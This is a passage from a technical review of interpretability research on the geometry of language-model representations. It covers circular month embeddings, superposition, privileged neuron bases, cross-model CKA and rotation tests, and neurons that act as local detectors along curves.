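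Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. With enough dimensions, and under a simplifying assumption about M, the dot product of two word vectors equals their score.

The paper then assumes a symmetry, that the score for two months depends only on the time between them, and finds that this roughly holds in real text. Given this symmetry, the strongest directions of the word vectors must be sine and cosine waves over the calendar, and a sine and a cosine of the same frequency trace a circle.

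As a small example, suppose that each of the four seasons has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −0.6 with its opposite. The matrix M then has eigenvalues of 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The two strongest directions hold 80% of the total squared length. They place spring, summer, autumn and winter at (0.89, 0), (0, 0.89), (−0.89, 0) and (0, −0.89), which are evenly spaced points on a circle. The same theory predicts an open curve with ripples for years, which do not wrap around as months do. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model.

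They also deleted every sentence in which two months occur together and retrained the word vectors. The circle survived at moderate numbers of dimensions. They argue that the season affects the use of many other words, and that these words jointly produce the circle, with large eigenvalues that local changes to the data barely affect.

This is good evidence that training data can determine shape. It is not evidence about orientation, because the scores fix only the dot products of the word vectors, which rotation doesn't change. The derivation is exact only for word-embedding models. For language models, which compute a new vector for each token in context, the evidence is that the predicted shapes match the observed ones.

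Prieto and colleagues reach a similar view from the side of superposition. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and restores it, on lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each chunk of Wikipedia text. Apart from the data, the set-up was that of Elhage and colleagues. The restored value of word i, before the ReLU, is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all the other words. In the original account the sum is noise that the ReLU must remove. But if two words often occur together, an overlap between their directions makes each of them evidence for the other. "December" helps to restore "Christmas". For 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the network restored the word better with its context than from the word alone.

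Overlap of this kind produced clusters of related words and a circle of months. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions but kept the text the same, the directions for the months moved towards right angles to one another and the circle disappeared. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, brought clusters back, because the network can use smaller weights when related words share directions. The arrangement therefore depends on the network's size and training method as well as the data.

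Data correlations cannot fully explain the geometry. Prieto and colleagues show this with a network that had to predict the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, yet the network's city vectors contained a map. Keeping only the two directions that encode the map's coordinates left accuracy at 93%, compared with 98% for the intact network, and deleting only those two reduced it to 22%. In this case the task created the geometry, but the experiment did not tie either direction to a single neuron.

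### The exception for MLP neurons

The rotation argument does not apply to MLP activations, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues tested the consequences by applying a ReLU to the stored vector, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and training networks with ten features and five neurons.

When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron encoded exactly one feature. When each was active at most 4% of the time, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, enough for each feature to have its own.

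This second code is superposition, because ten features share five dimensions, but its features are aligned with the neurons. Each neuron belongs to four of the ten pairs, so silencing one removes half the squared length of four features and leaves the other six unchanged. If the features were evenly spread across the neurons, all ten would lose about a fifth of their squared length. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the example, which is that the network doesn't need its hidden ReLU. Given a bias term, training makes the ReLU behave as if it were absent. But they also found neuron-aligned features in networks that had to compute absolute values, which requires the ReLU.

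The exception gives each MLP neuron a fixed position relative to the cloud of token vectors, which the theory does not give residual-stream coordinates. Suppose we rotate a whole model's residual stream by O and adjust the weights to match. A neuron's input vector k and the token's vector x rotate together, so the neuron's activation stays the same, since (Ok)·(Ox) = k·x. Its output vector also rotates with the cloud, but every coordinate's value changes.

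But two networks that each have a privileged basis may still assign features to neurons differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features from different random starting points, with a ReLU on the neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks encoded nearly all the features. But their neurons combined the shared features differently, and almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

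They then used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a longer list of numbers that are usually zero, to separate the features again. The match between the networks rose sharply at 16 and 32 neurons but fell at 8, where the two networks shared few features. In these small networks, at least, chance largely determined which neurons carried a feature, but not which features the networks learned.

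### Whether superposition settles the question

De Varda and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic without their axes being arbitrary. Longon and colleagues calculate that a unit mixing three independent features in equal parts has a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each. A random mixture of 1,000 equally strong features typically has a correlation of only about 0.03 with any one of them. So the first unit, though polysemantic, carries far more information about its three features than a randomly chosen direction does.

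Superposition concerns the number of features relative to dimensions, not whether features align with the axes. Toy networks can have one without the other, as the pair code shows. Whether the axes are privileged in real models therefore has to be tested, and de Varda and colleagues' rotation tests suggest that residual-stream coordinates are, to a small degree. Elementwise functions cannot directly explain this, since none acts on those coordinates. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a coordinate may inherit the selectivity of MLP neurons if a few of them supply most of its input, or that the optimizer used in training may be responsible.

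The theory also predicts little about dominant directions. Squared distance depends on feature values as well as overlaps, so a feature with a huge value at one token could dominate the cloud even if its direction were spread evenly over every coordinate. The toy networks cannot produce such a token, because their feature values never exceed 1, and they have no attention or normalization. They provide evidence about how a network arranges many features of similar strength. The theory is consistent with a group of neurons, or even a single neuron, driving one feature to an extreme value.

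## Comparing models: shared shape and the meaning of native axes

Nothing makes the neuron at a given position play the same role in two language models that start from different random weights. Comparing such models therefore tests how much their geometry depends on individual neurons. If the models arrange words alike although their neurons differ, the arrangement does not require any particular neuron. The comparison can also test whether the coordinate axes are arbitrary.

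### The same arrangement in different models

The simplest geometry to compare is that of the token vectors a model stores before any layer runs. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared these vectors within three model families: GPT-2, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. Models in one family split text into the same tokens, so each token has a vector in every model of that family. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors in each model, and correlated the results across models. Cosines don't change when all the vectors rotate together, and they can be compared between models of different widths.

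Most pairs of models within a family correlated highly, but the Gemma 2 models matched poorly. The larger Llama 3 models, which store separate vectors for reading and for predicting a token, matched only in the vectors for predicting. Lee and colleagues do not explain either exception. They also wrote each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, and most tokens had similar weights in other models of the family. They assume that models in one family share much of their training data, so these results show agreement only between closely related models.

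Comparisons across families mostly use centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Move the centre of each model's cloud to the origin, and let K be the table of dot products between all pairs of points in one model and L the same table for the other. Then

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if they are proportional and, with a correction for small samples, about 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating a cloud or rescaling it uniformly has no effect.

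In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) applied CKA to 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One test used 40 concepts, each in 100 Wikipedia passages, and compared how a concept's representation varied across passages. The other placed about 300 words in the same prompts and compared the words with one another. In both, CKA at matching relative depths stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models, dropping modestly near the last layers. Agreement was much lower when Hu and colleagues scrambled which words appeared in which prompts, or when they compared the models with older word vectors based on co-occurrence. The shared shape therefore reflects more than which words tend to occur together.

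The agreement between models extends to how context moves word vectors. Hu and colleagues measured how far and in which direction each word's vector moved when they replaced a neutral prompt with one about, for example, the feelings the word evokes. No single direction dominated these movements. They predicted a held-out word's movement in one model from a weighted average of other words' movements in that model, using weights from a different model. These predictions were clearly better than those from shuffled weights.

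Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared directions that affect a model's output. For a given layer they averaged, over many texts, how a small change to a token's vector alters the final-layer vectors. This gives a matrix J. If uₜ is the vector the model uses to score word t as an output, then

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

is the direction at that layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word. They compared these directions for 1,456 words in 207 pairs of models from different families. CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end, against 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The output vectors alone gave 0.64, and trained output vectors combined with randomly reset layers gave 0.57, so the trained layers account for a real part of the agreement.

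Murphy and Brostow also tested directly whether the models differ by a rotation. For 56 pairings of models from different families, they found the rotation that best mapped the directions of 6,000 words in one model onto those of the same words in the other. Because the models differ in width, the rotation acts on a matched subspace. They then took 300 words not used in the fit, rotated each word's direction into the second model and added it to that model's residual stream. They ranked 2,499 other words by how much the addition changed their probability, and compared this ranking with the one produced by the second model's own direction for the same word. The rank correlation was 0.78 at mid-depth and 0.72 in late layers. A linear map that could also stretch and shear scored 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of its score.

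Normalization explains part of this result. Murphy and Brostow prove that if the layers read the residual stream through RMSNorm, the only linear changes of coordinates that the rest of the network can absorb are rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings. What a model computes therefore fixes its angles, but two models need not have the same angles. To explain why they would, Murphy and Brostow appeal to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that networks trained on different data converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They leave the test to future work.

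### What the shared shape implies for single neurons

The largest GPT-2 has 307,200 MLP neurons, more than eight times as many as the smallest, so their neurons cannot correspond one to one. Yet Lee and colleagues found that the GPT-2 models arrange their stored token vectors similarly. MLP neurons do not help produce these vectors when the model runs, so silencing all of them would leave the vectors unchanged. The neurons could have affected the arrangement only during training.

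Deeper in the network, where neurons do contribute to the shape, models with different neurons can also have similar shapes. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites a 2020 comparison by Wu and colleagues in which language models of different architectures had similar representations overall, although their individual neurons differed. If many different sets of neurons lead to the same shape, the shape is more likely explained by what the models have in common, such as the training text and the task of predicting it.

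This argument is about neurons across models, so it does not show whether a single neuron in one model supplies a dominant direction that many neurons supply in another.

The agreement is also approximate, and CKA gives most of its weight to strong directions. If a centred cloud in 768 dimensions has a fifth of its squared length along its strongest direction and the rest spread evenly, that direction accounts for 98% of ‖K‖², because ‖K‖ depends on the squares of the shares. Two models could therefore score highly while sharing little beyond a few strong directions. Murphy and Brostow partly guard against this by comparing cosines instead of raw dot products, and by checking that each word's ten nearest neighbours also agree across models.

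Hu and colleagues also left out words at the start of a sentence and put the studied word near the end of each prompt, so their clouds do not include the first tokens, where a single neuron would have the best chance of a large effect.

### The rotation test

Cosines and CKA give no information about the axes. To test the axes, de Varda and colleagues compared a model's native coordinates with rotated versions of the same representations. They used 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of Mamba (which is not a transformer), and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. All the tests use residual-stream coordinates.

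The comparison of two models has four steps:

1. Give both models the same 627 sentences and average each coordinate over the tokens of a sentence, so that every coordinate has one value per sentence.
2. For each coordinate of the target model, find the coordinate of the source model that correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively, on 60% of the sentences.
3. Measure the correlation of each matched pair on a held-out 20%, and average over the target's coordinates.
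4. Rotate the source model's cloud and repeat the matching.

A rotation in many dimensions consists of turns in separate planes. De Varda and colleagues drew ten random rotations and applied a fraction α of every turn, from 0 (the native axes) to 1 (the full rotation) in steps of 0.1, then averaged the results over the ten rotations. They also searched for the best rotation by starting from the native axes and adjusting them step by step to raise the score on the training sentences.

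The native score should equal the score after a random rotation if the axes are arbitrary, and the best possible score if each axis has an exact counterpart in the target. A fully aligned code would be easy to recognize. For example, suppose the source cloud fills 768 dimensions evenly and a target coordinate equals one of the source's coordinates. The native match would be 1. After a random rotation, each new axis would contain only a small part of the original axis, and even the best match among the 768 would have a correlation of about 0.12.

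The measured differences were far smaller. The table shows how much the correlation fell after a full random rotation, and in how many models, or pairs of models, the native axes did better.

| Target | Loss after random rotation | Native axes better in |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another language model | 0.021 (0.27 to 0.25) | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, first set of sentences | 0.011 (0.065 to 0.054) | 12 of 12 models |
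| Brain responses, second set of sentences | 0.019 (0.071 to 0.052) | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical against ungrammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct against incorrect category of a noun | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Ratings of the emotion words convey | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

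Each comparison paired Pythia-160M with another model, including a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest native score, 0.30, but rotation lowered this score by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Models with the same architecture and size are thus more alike overall, but their similarity does not depend noticeably more on their native axes.

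The brain data came from people who read the same 627 sentences during fMRI scans. For each voxel, a small volume of tissue, in the brain's language regions, de Varda and colleagues looked for the single best-matching coordinate. The correlations are tiny partly because the recordings are noisy. Even for the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. The effect in the second experiment is also fragile, since it became marginal when de Varda and colleagues matched only on positive correlations, because of the largest GPT-2 model.

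### Reading a small and consistent effect

A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of shared variance, and 0.25 to about 6%. Using the native axes therefore helps very little in predicting a coordinate of one model from a single coordinate of another.

The score after random rotation is much higher than an even cloud would give, probably because of the cloud's shape. If one direction holds a fifth of a cloud's variance, a randomly chosen axis typically has a correlation of about √0.2, or 0.45, with that direction. Random axes from two models that share the direction would then correlate at about 0.2, even if the models shared nothing else. Most of the 0.27 may therefore come from a few strong directions that the models share, and only the last 0.02 depends on the choice of axes. De Varda and colleagues do report that in the late layers of the largest GPT-2 every coordinate loads on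 one shared direction.

The difference is consistent enough that chance is a poor explanation. For the model comparison, its 95% confidence interval is 0.016 to 0.027, and the loss grew with the amount of rotation in every pair. The p-value of 0.0005 is the smallest the test can give for twelve pairs, and any effect with the same sign in all twelve would produce it, so it is evidence of the effect's consistency but not its size. The twelve pairs are also not fully independent, because they share one reference model and several of the others differ only in size. But the native axes also did better on average for all eight targets at all four depths for which the paper gives results, and the difference was statistically significant in 28 of those 32 combinations.

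The native axes scored well below the best rotation, and the optimized axes beat them for every target and model. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes "partially canonical". Fitting a separate rotation for each task could inflate the optimum, so they also fitted one rotation for all 16 linguistic tasks together. It scored 0.78 on grammaticality and between 0.58 and 0.68 on the others, within 0.015 of the separate rotations. A rotated axis can point in any direction, so a high score mainly shows that the information lies along some direction. Most of these directions evidently combine many coordinates.

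The gap is smaller for the brain data. Across all language-selective voxels, the average correlations in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second experiment they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the value for native axes is about a third of the way from the value for random axes to the value for the best rotation.

De Varda and colleagues excluded each sentence's first token from the averages, along with the last if it was punctuation or a special token. In most of the models, these tokens had vectors orders of magnitude longer than the others, which inflated the results. The small effect therefore comes from ordinary tokens, not from extreme values at a few positions. The exclusion also means that the test doesn't cover the tokens where particular coordinates stand out most.

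### Sparser readouts, and growth during training

Slightly special axes could be useful to a model if they let information be read from fewer coordinates. De Varda and colleagues fitted a linear predictor for each linguistic property from the model's coordinates and measured how concentrated its weights were, using kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In all 12 models, the weights were more concentrated for the native axes than for rotated ones. They suggest that this reduces interference between properties, but they did not test that. Because they fitted the predictors themselves, the result does not show that the model's own later layers read the information in the same way.

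The advantage of the native axes seems to be mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed in random seed and data order, at five sizes and 29 published training checkpoints. Before training, the native axes were ahead by 0.003 on average, which is not distinguishable from zero. After 143,000 steps the lead was 0.014, and the largest increase came after about step 30,000.

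In the two largest Pythia sizes, the two models' distances between sentences grew more similar throughout training, while the matching score for single coordinates peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. This is what one would expect if no fixed set of coordinates carries the shape of the representations. The small advantage of the native axes grows over the later part of training. The cause is unsettled, but it may be Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately.

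### Vision networks and recurring neurons

De Varda and colleagues took their matching procedure from Khosla and colleagues (2026), who applied it to networks for vision and hearing and to the sensory areas of the brain. Native axes also matched across those systems better than rotated ones, and their match came much closer to that of the best possible rotation than it does in language models. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require each representation to support many kinds of structure at once, which would favour mixed axes. Another difference is that the language results come from the residual stream. The three Mamba models behaved much like the transformers, so attention is probably not the cause of the gap.

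Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, first tested whether a vision network can work equally well with any axes. They took a network trained to classify small images with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to one layer's values just before the nonlinear function, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later ones. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The axes therefore matter in a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each value separately.

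Yet the networks did not use the same axes. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting points and searched for the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total match. The match hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained ones. But when two networks shared their first two blocks, which were frozen, the neurons in their later layers matched much better. A network can thus depend on its own axes even if another network has different ones.

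Some MLP neurons do recur across language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) correlated neuron activations over 100 million tokens in GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had close counterparts across the seeds. Some of these, called entropy neurons, act mainly through normalization and may have an effect out of proportion to their number. Still, the small share fits poorly with the claim that the models' common shape depends on a common set of neurons.

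### Why difficult tasks could make neurons recur

Yamins and Nayebi offer a theory of why similar neurons recur across networks. It builds on Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, according to which harder tasks have fewer solutions, and any two solutions to them must be more alike. In the theory, layers from two networks are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one layer's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their neurons match one to one, apart from order and scale.

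Their first theorem states that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, for the neurons that the task uses. The proof depends on the bend in the nonlinear function. Suppose two neurons in network P have inputs z₁ and z₂. After a ReLU, their outputs are flat on one side of the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 and sloped on the other. If network Q has the same inputs rotated by 53 degrees, as in the earlier example, its outputs bend along the lines 0.6z₁ − 0.8z₂ = 0 and 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ = 0. Any weighted sum of Q's outputs can bend only along Q's lines, so no linear map can turn them into P's outputs. A linear map can relate the two networks' outputs only if their bends coincide, and the position of a bend identifies a neuron.

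The theorem also gives a minimum for how many neurons must match. Let d be the number of neurons in the layer, and m the smallest number that any network of the same overall design must use there to perform the task as well. Then

matched share of neurons ≥ m / d

If a layer has 3,072 neurons and the task requires at least 1,000 of them, about a third must have counterparts in the other network. A second set of theorems shows that agreement at the last layer implies agreement at the earlier ones under further conditions, chiefly that the layers contain no redundant neurons.

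Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi derive a version with a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch between the two networks. They do not calculate the penalty's constants for any real model, and a large enough penalty makes the minimum meaningless. They guess that m/d is moderate or high in large models. In GPT-2, 1 to 5% of neurons recur across models trained from different seeds, which suggests that the guess is too high or that such models are too far from the theorem's conditions for it to be very informative.

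The theory does not extend to the residual stream, because no nonlinear function is applied to each of its coordinates separately. Yamins and Nayebi find that a linear map may align the residual streams of two transformers even if their coordinates don't match. They use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who tested residual-stream coordinates, found no special axes in image transformers. De Varda and colleagues' small positive result in the residual stream needs a different explanation, such as the influence of recurring MLP neurons.

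Even where the theory applies, it does not imply that neurons have any special influence over the geometry. A hard task forces two networks to share a shape and some matching neurons, so neurons recur across networks for the same reason the shape does.

### Alignment without causation

Rotation doesn't change a cloud's shape, so the 0.021 difference shows only that the cloud's structure is slightly aligned with the coordinate axes.

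The rotation test also does not show what produced that alignment. It gives the same score whether one MLP neuron writes nearly all of a coordinate's value or hundreds of neurons and attention heads each add a little. De Varda and colleagues propose checking whether the coordinates that match best across models receive their input from MLP neurons that also recur across models. This would trace a coordinate to its source, but finding out whether the cloud changes without that neuron requires switching it off.

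## Neurons as local detectors within a larger structure

An MLP neuron activates when its input points far enough along the neuron's input vector, so it may act as a detector within a geometry already present in the residual stream. This is easiest to study for continuous quantities such as dates, places and counts, which language models often represent along a curve.

Suppose the twelve months lie on a circle of radius 1. A neuron has an input vector k of length 1 that points at July and a threshold of 0.8 (a constant that many neurons subtract, omitted from the formula in the first section). Its activation is ReLU(x·k − 0.8), which is 0.2 for July, 0.07 for June and August, and 0 for the other nine months. Twelve such neurons, one per month, cover the circle with overlapping ranges. If the points lay on a straight line instead, a neuron like this could not respond only to those in the middle.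 The dot product only rises or only falls along a line, so the neuron would be active for everything beyond some point.

If the circle of months exists before the neurons respond to it, silencing the July neuron moves three months slightly and leaves the other nine in place. But neurons that each act along one stretch of a curve could also build it, since their contributions can add up to a gradual bend. A local response alone doesn't show whether a neuron only responds to the curve or helps to make it.

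### Space and time neurons

The best-known early example is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Llama-2 models, then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the true location or date. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the map explained 91% of the variance in the location of places worldwide and 84% in the year a historical figure died, for names not used in the fit.

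They then searched for MLP neurons whose input or output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the fitted map. The residual stream's position along those vectors tracked location or date for every type of name in the data. One neuron in the smallest model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

Gurnee and Tegmark chose these neurons because they resembled a direction the fit had already found. The neurons are good evidence that the model uses the direction, but not that any of them creates it. Gurnee and Tegmark thought individual neurons were generally the wrong level of analysis, because they expected features to be in superposition. They conjectured that the model represents a place as a combination of the nearest points in a mesh of reference points. Later work found something similar for counts.

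### Counting characters

The most detailed study of such a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Anthropic first published in October 2025. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its tokens carry no character counts.

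Researchers rewrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters. They then averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among these 150 averages, which formed a twisting curve like a helix.

A curve lets the model represent the counts better than a straight line would. With 150 counts on a line, either neighbouring counts are too close to tell apart or the vectors for high counts become very long, and normalization would remove most of that length. On a curve, all the counts can have vectors of similar length and still be far apart. Packing the curve into six dimensions makes it ripple, so the cosine between the vectors for two counts is high for neighbours, negative for counts further apart, and positive again beyond that. Gurnee and colleagues found the same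 pattern when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours and repelling all the others.

Ten learned features responded locally. They came from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoders described earlier. Much like a neuron, each feature takes a dot product with the residual stream, applies a threshold and has an output vector. But researchers train these features after the model is finished, and no unit in the model corresponds to one of them. One feature was active for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the counts rose. Usually two were active at once, and interpolating between them reproduced the whole curve with only slight kinks.

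Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Zeroing its subspace at one early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line contained 42 characters. At the prompt's last two tokens, the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 with the average for another count, within the six-dimensional subspace, and this changed whether the model broke the line. The replacement moves those tokens along the curve without changing the curve.

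The curve comes mainly from attention heads, whose outputs affected the count about four times as much as those of the MLPs. In the first layer, each important head's output seemed to lie along a single line, and only the sum of these outputs was curved. Five of these heads gave an R² of 0.93 for the count, and eleven heads across two layers gave 0.97.

No single neuron could have done this, because a neuron's term has rank one. A curve that extends in six independent directions needs at least six such terms, unless some of the directions were already present. Gurnee and colleagues did not study the MLPs further after finding that their effect was smaller, and they did not measure individual neurons. They show that learned features tile the curve, and MLP neurons may do the same or help refine its shape. The closest evidence about neurons comes from earlier work they cite, which found MLP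 neurons that respond periodically to a token's position in the text.

### Regions and shattered curves

Instead of looking for a curve of a known quantity, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the whole cloud into regions without specifying any concept in advance. Their method is a mixture of factor analyzers, which models a residual-stream vector x in region k as

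x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which points in that region vary, z says how far x extends along each of them, and ε is noise. Training adjusts the centres and directions to make the observed vectors as probable as possible.

They trained 12 such mixtures on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with between 1,000 and 32,000 regions and ten directions in each. Narrow regions covered a single word, such as "in", across many contexts, and broad ones covered a theme, such as films. A concept such as emotion usually took up several neighbouring regions. Even with 32,000 regions, most of Llama's were broad, while most of Gemma's had become narrow, so the two models seem to group tokens differently.

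In most settings, moving a token's vector towards a region's centre steered the model's output better than adding a sparse autoencoder feature, and it leaves the rest of the cloud unchanged. The regions are not neurons. Even the directions within a region are arbitrary, because rotating the columns of Wₖ among themselves gives the same model, so only the subspace they span has meaning.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a related problem with small units in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the opening post of a series. Its researchers found a curved set of representations that orders words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Twenty-three sparse autoencoder features reconstructed this set, but none of their automatic labels mentioned rhyme. The labels included words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Port",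 and boundaries between XML tags. The post calls this "shattering". A neuron that responded along one stretch of the set would probably be misread in the same way, as a detector for a prefix.

The post demonstrates steering with a small image model of a car in a valley. Moving the model's representation along the curve of car positions moved the car smoothly, while moving it in a straight line between two positions produced garbled output along the way.

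A clean curve may not contain everything a model uses. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month comes four months after June, and it answered 36.3% correctly. They then added small trainable matrices and trained them only to bring the representations of the two numbers in each question (June counts as 6) closer to ideal circles in 14 dimensions. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as the 71.9% from ordinary training on the answers.

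Todd and colleagues then copied the sharpened circles into the original model, but accuracy was almost unchanged at 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most. Training on the circles had therefore changed something else that affected accuracy. Similarly, a unit that seems only to read a visible curve may also affect directions that nobody has plotted.

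### Small sets of neurons that control an answer

Of the studies since 2023, the two that work directly with MLP neurons reach stronger conclusions about behaviour. Arora and colleagues, whose search for small sets of units behind verb agreement came up earlier, also ran it on sparse autoencoder features. The sentences were of four kinds, such as "The athlete that the managers like …". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb. The score for a set of the highest-ranked units, with all others again held at their averages, is its faithfulness:

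faithfulness = (preference with only the set running − preference with all units averaged) / (preference of the intact model − preference with all units averaged)

For example, if the intact model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, the fully averaged model scores them equally, and the model with only the set running scores the right verb 3.6 points higher, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula to all the units outside the set and should be near 0.

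With a better way of estimating each unit's effect, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reached nearly perfect values on both scores. Neurons were also as sparse a basis as the sparse autoencoder features. The sentences all come from simple templates, so these 200 neurons may not cover subject-verb agreement in general.

In a second test, they asked the model to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the method found 257 influential neurons. They hand-picked 23 whose automatic descriptions made sense and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for naming a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. In more than half of the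 50 questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

A neuron's effect may also depend on which other neurons are active with it. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for such groups by factoring a table of MLP activations. If A has one row per neuron and one column per token, they approximate it as

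A ≈ ZY

where each column of Z is a group of neurons with a weight for each, and Y states how strongly each group contributes to each token. The entries of Y cannot be negative, so a token's activations are a sum of groups and never involve subtracting one. The weights in Z can have either sign. The method also sets all but the largest weights in each column of Z to zero, which keeps the groups small. Multiplying a group by the neurons' output vectors gives the direction that the group writes to the residual stream.

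The neuron groups for the seven days of the week shared a core set, and each group also had neurons of its own. Shafran, Geiger and Geva amplified these sets in GPT-2 Large after the prompt "I think that" and measured how the scores of the day names changed.

| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's own | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday's own | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
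| Wednesday's own | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday's own | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday's own | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday's own | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday's own | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

The core neurons seem to move a token towards a region that represents days, and each day's own neurons seem to move it to a particular place within that region. This resembles the centre and local directions of a factor analyzer, except that here neurons supply both. This interpretation is inferred from output scores, since the experiment did not measure distances between the representations of the days.

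The features steered the model's text better than sparse autoencoder features did, but the paper tested fewer than 500 groups at a time. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), few studies have systematically compared the two methods at large scale.

### Moving a point without changing the cloud

These experiments show that single neurons and small groups of neurons can control what a model outputs. They provide much less evidence about the shape of the cloud of representations, because moving one point slightly can change an output.

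Suppose the final token's vector has length 100, and the model scores "Austin" and "Texas" by taking its dot products with two output vectors whose difference has length 1. If the token's vector extends 2 units in the direction from "Texas" to "Austin", then "Austin" scores 2 points higher. If one neuron supplies 3 units in that direction, removing it puts "Texas" ahead by 1 point. (Normalization before the scores rescales the lead but can't reverse it.) The removal moves the final token's vector by 3 units out of 100 and turns it by less than two degrees. At that layer, the vectors of tokens where the neuron was inactive don't change.

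The neuron therefore has a large effect because the token's representation lies near a boundary between answers, and the output vectors set that boundary. The neuron activates within this geometry rather than shaping it. This is also true when researchers scale up its activation, unless they push the representation outside its normal range.

In the verb experiment, the model still preferred the right verb with all but about 200 neurons held at their average values. Holding them there removes most of the variation that MLPs normally add to the cloud, which must change its shape considerably. Behaviour on this task thus depends on a small part of the geometry, so a change in behaviour is not a reliable measure of a change in the cloud, or the reverse.

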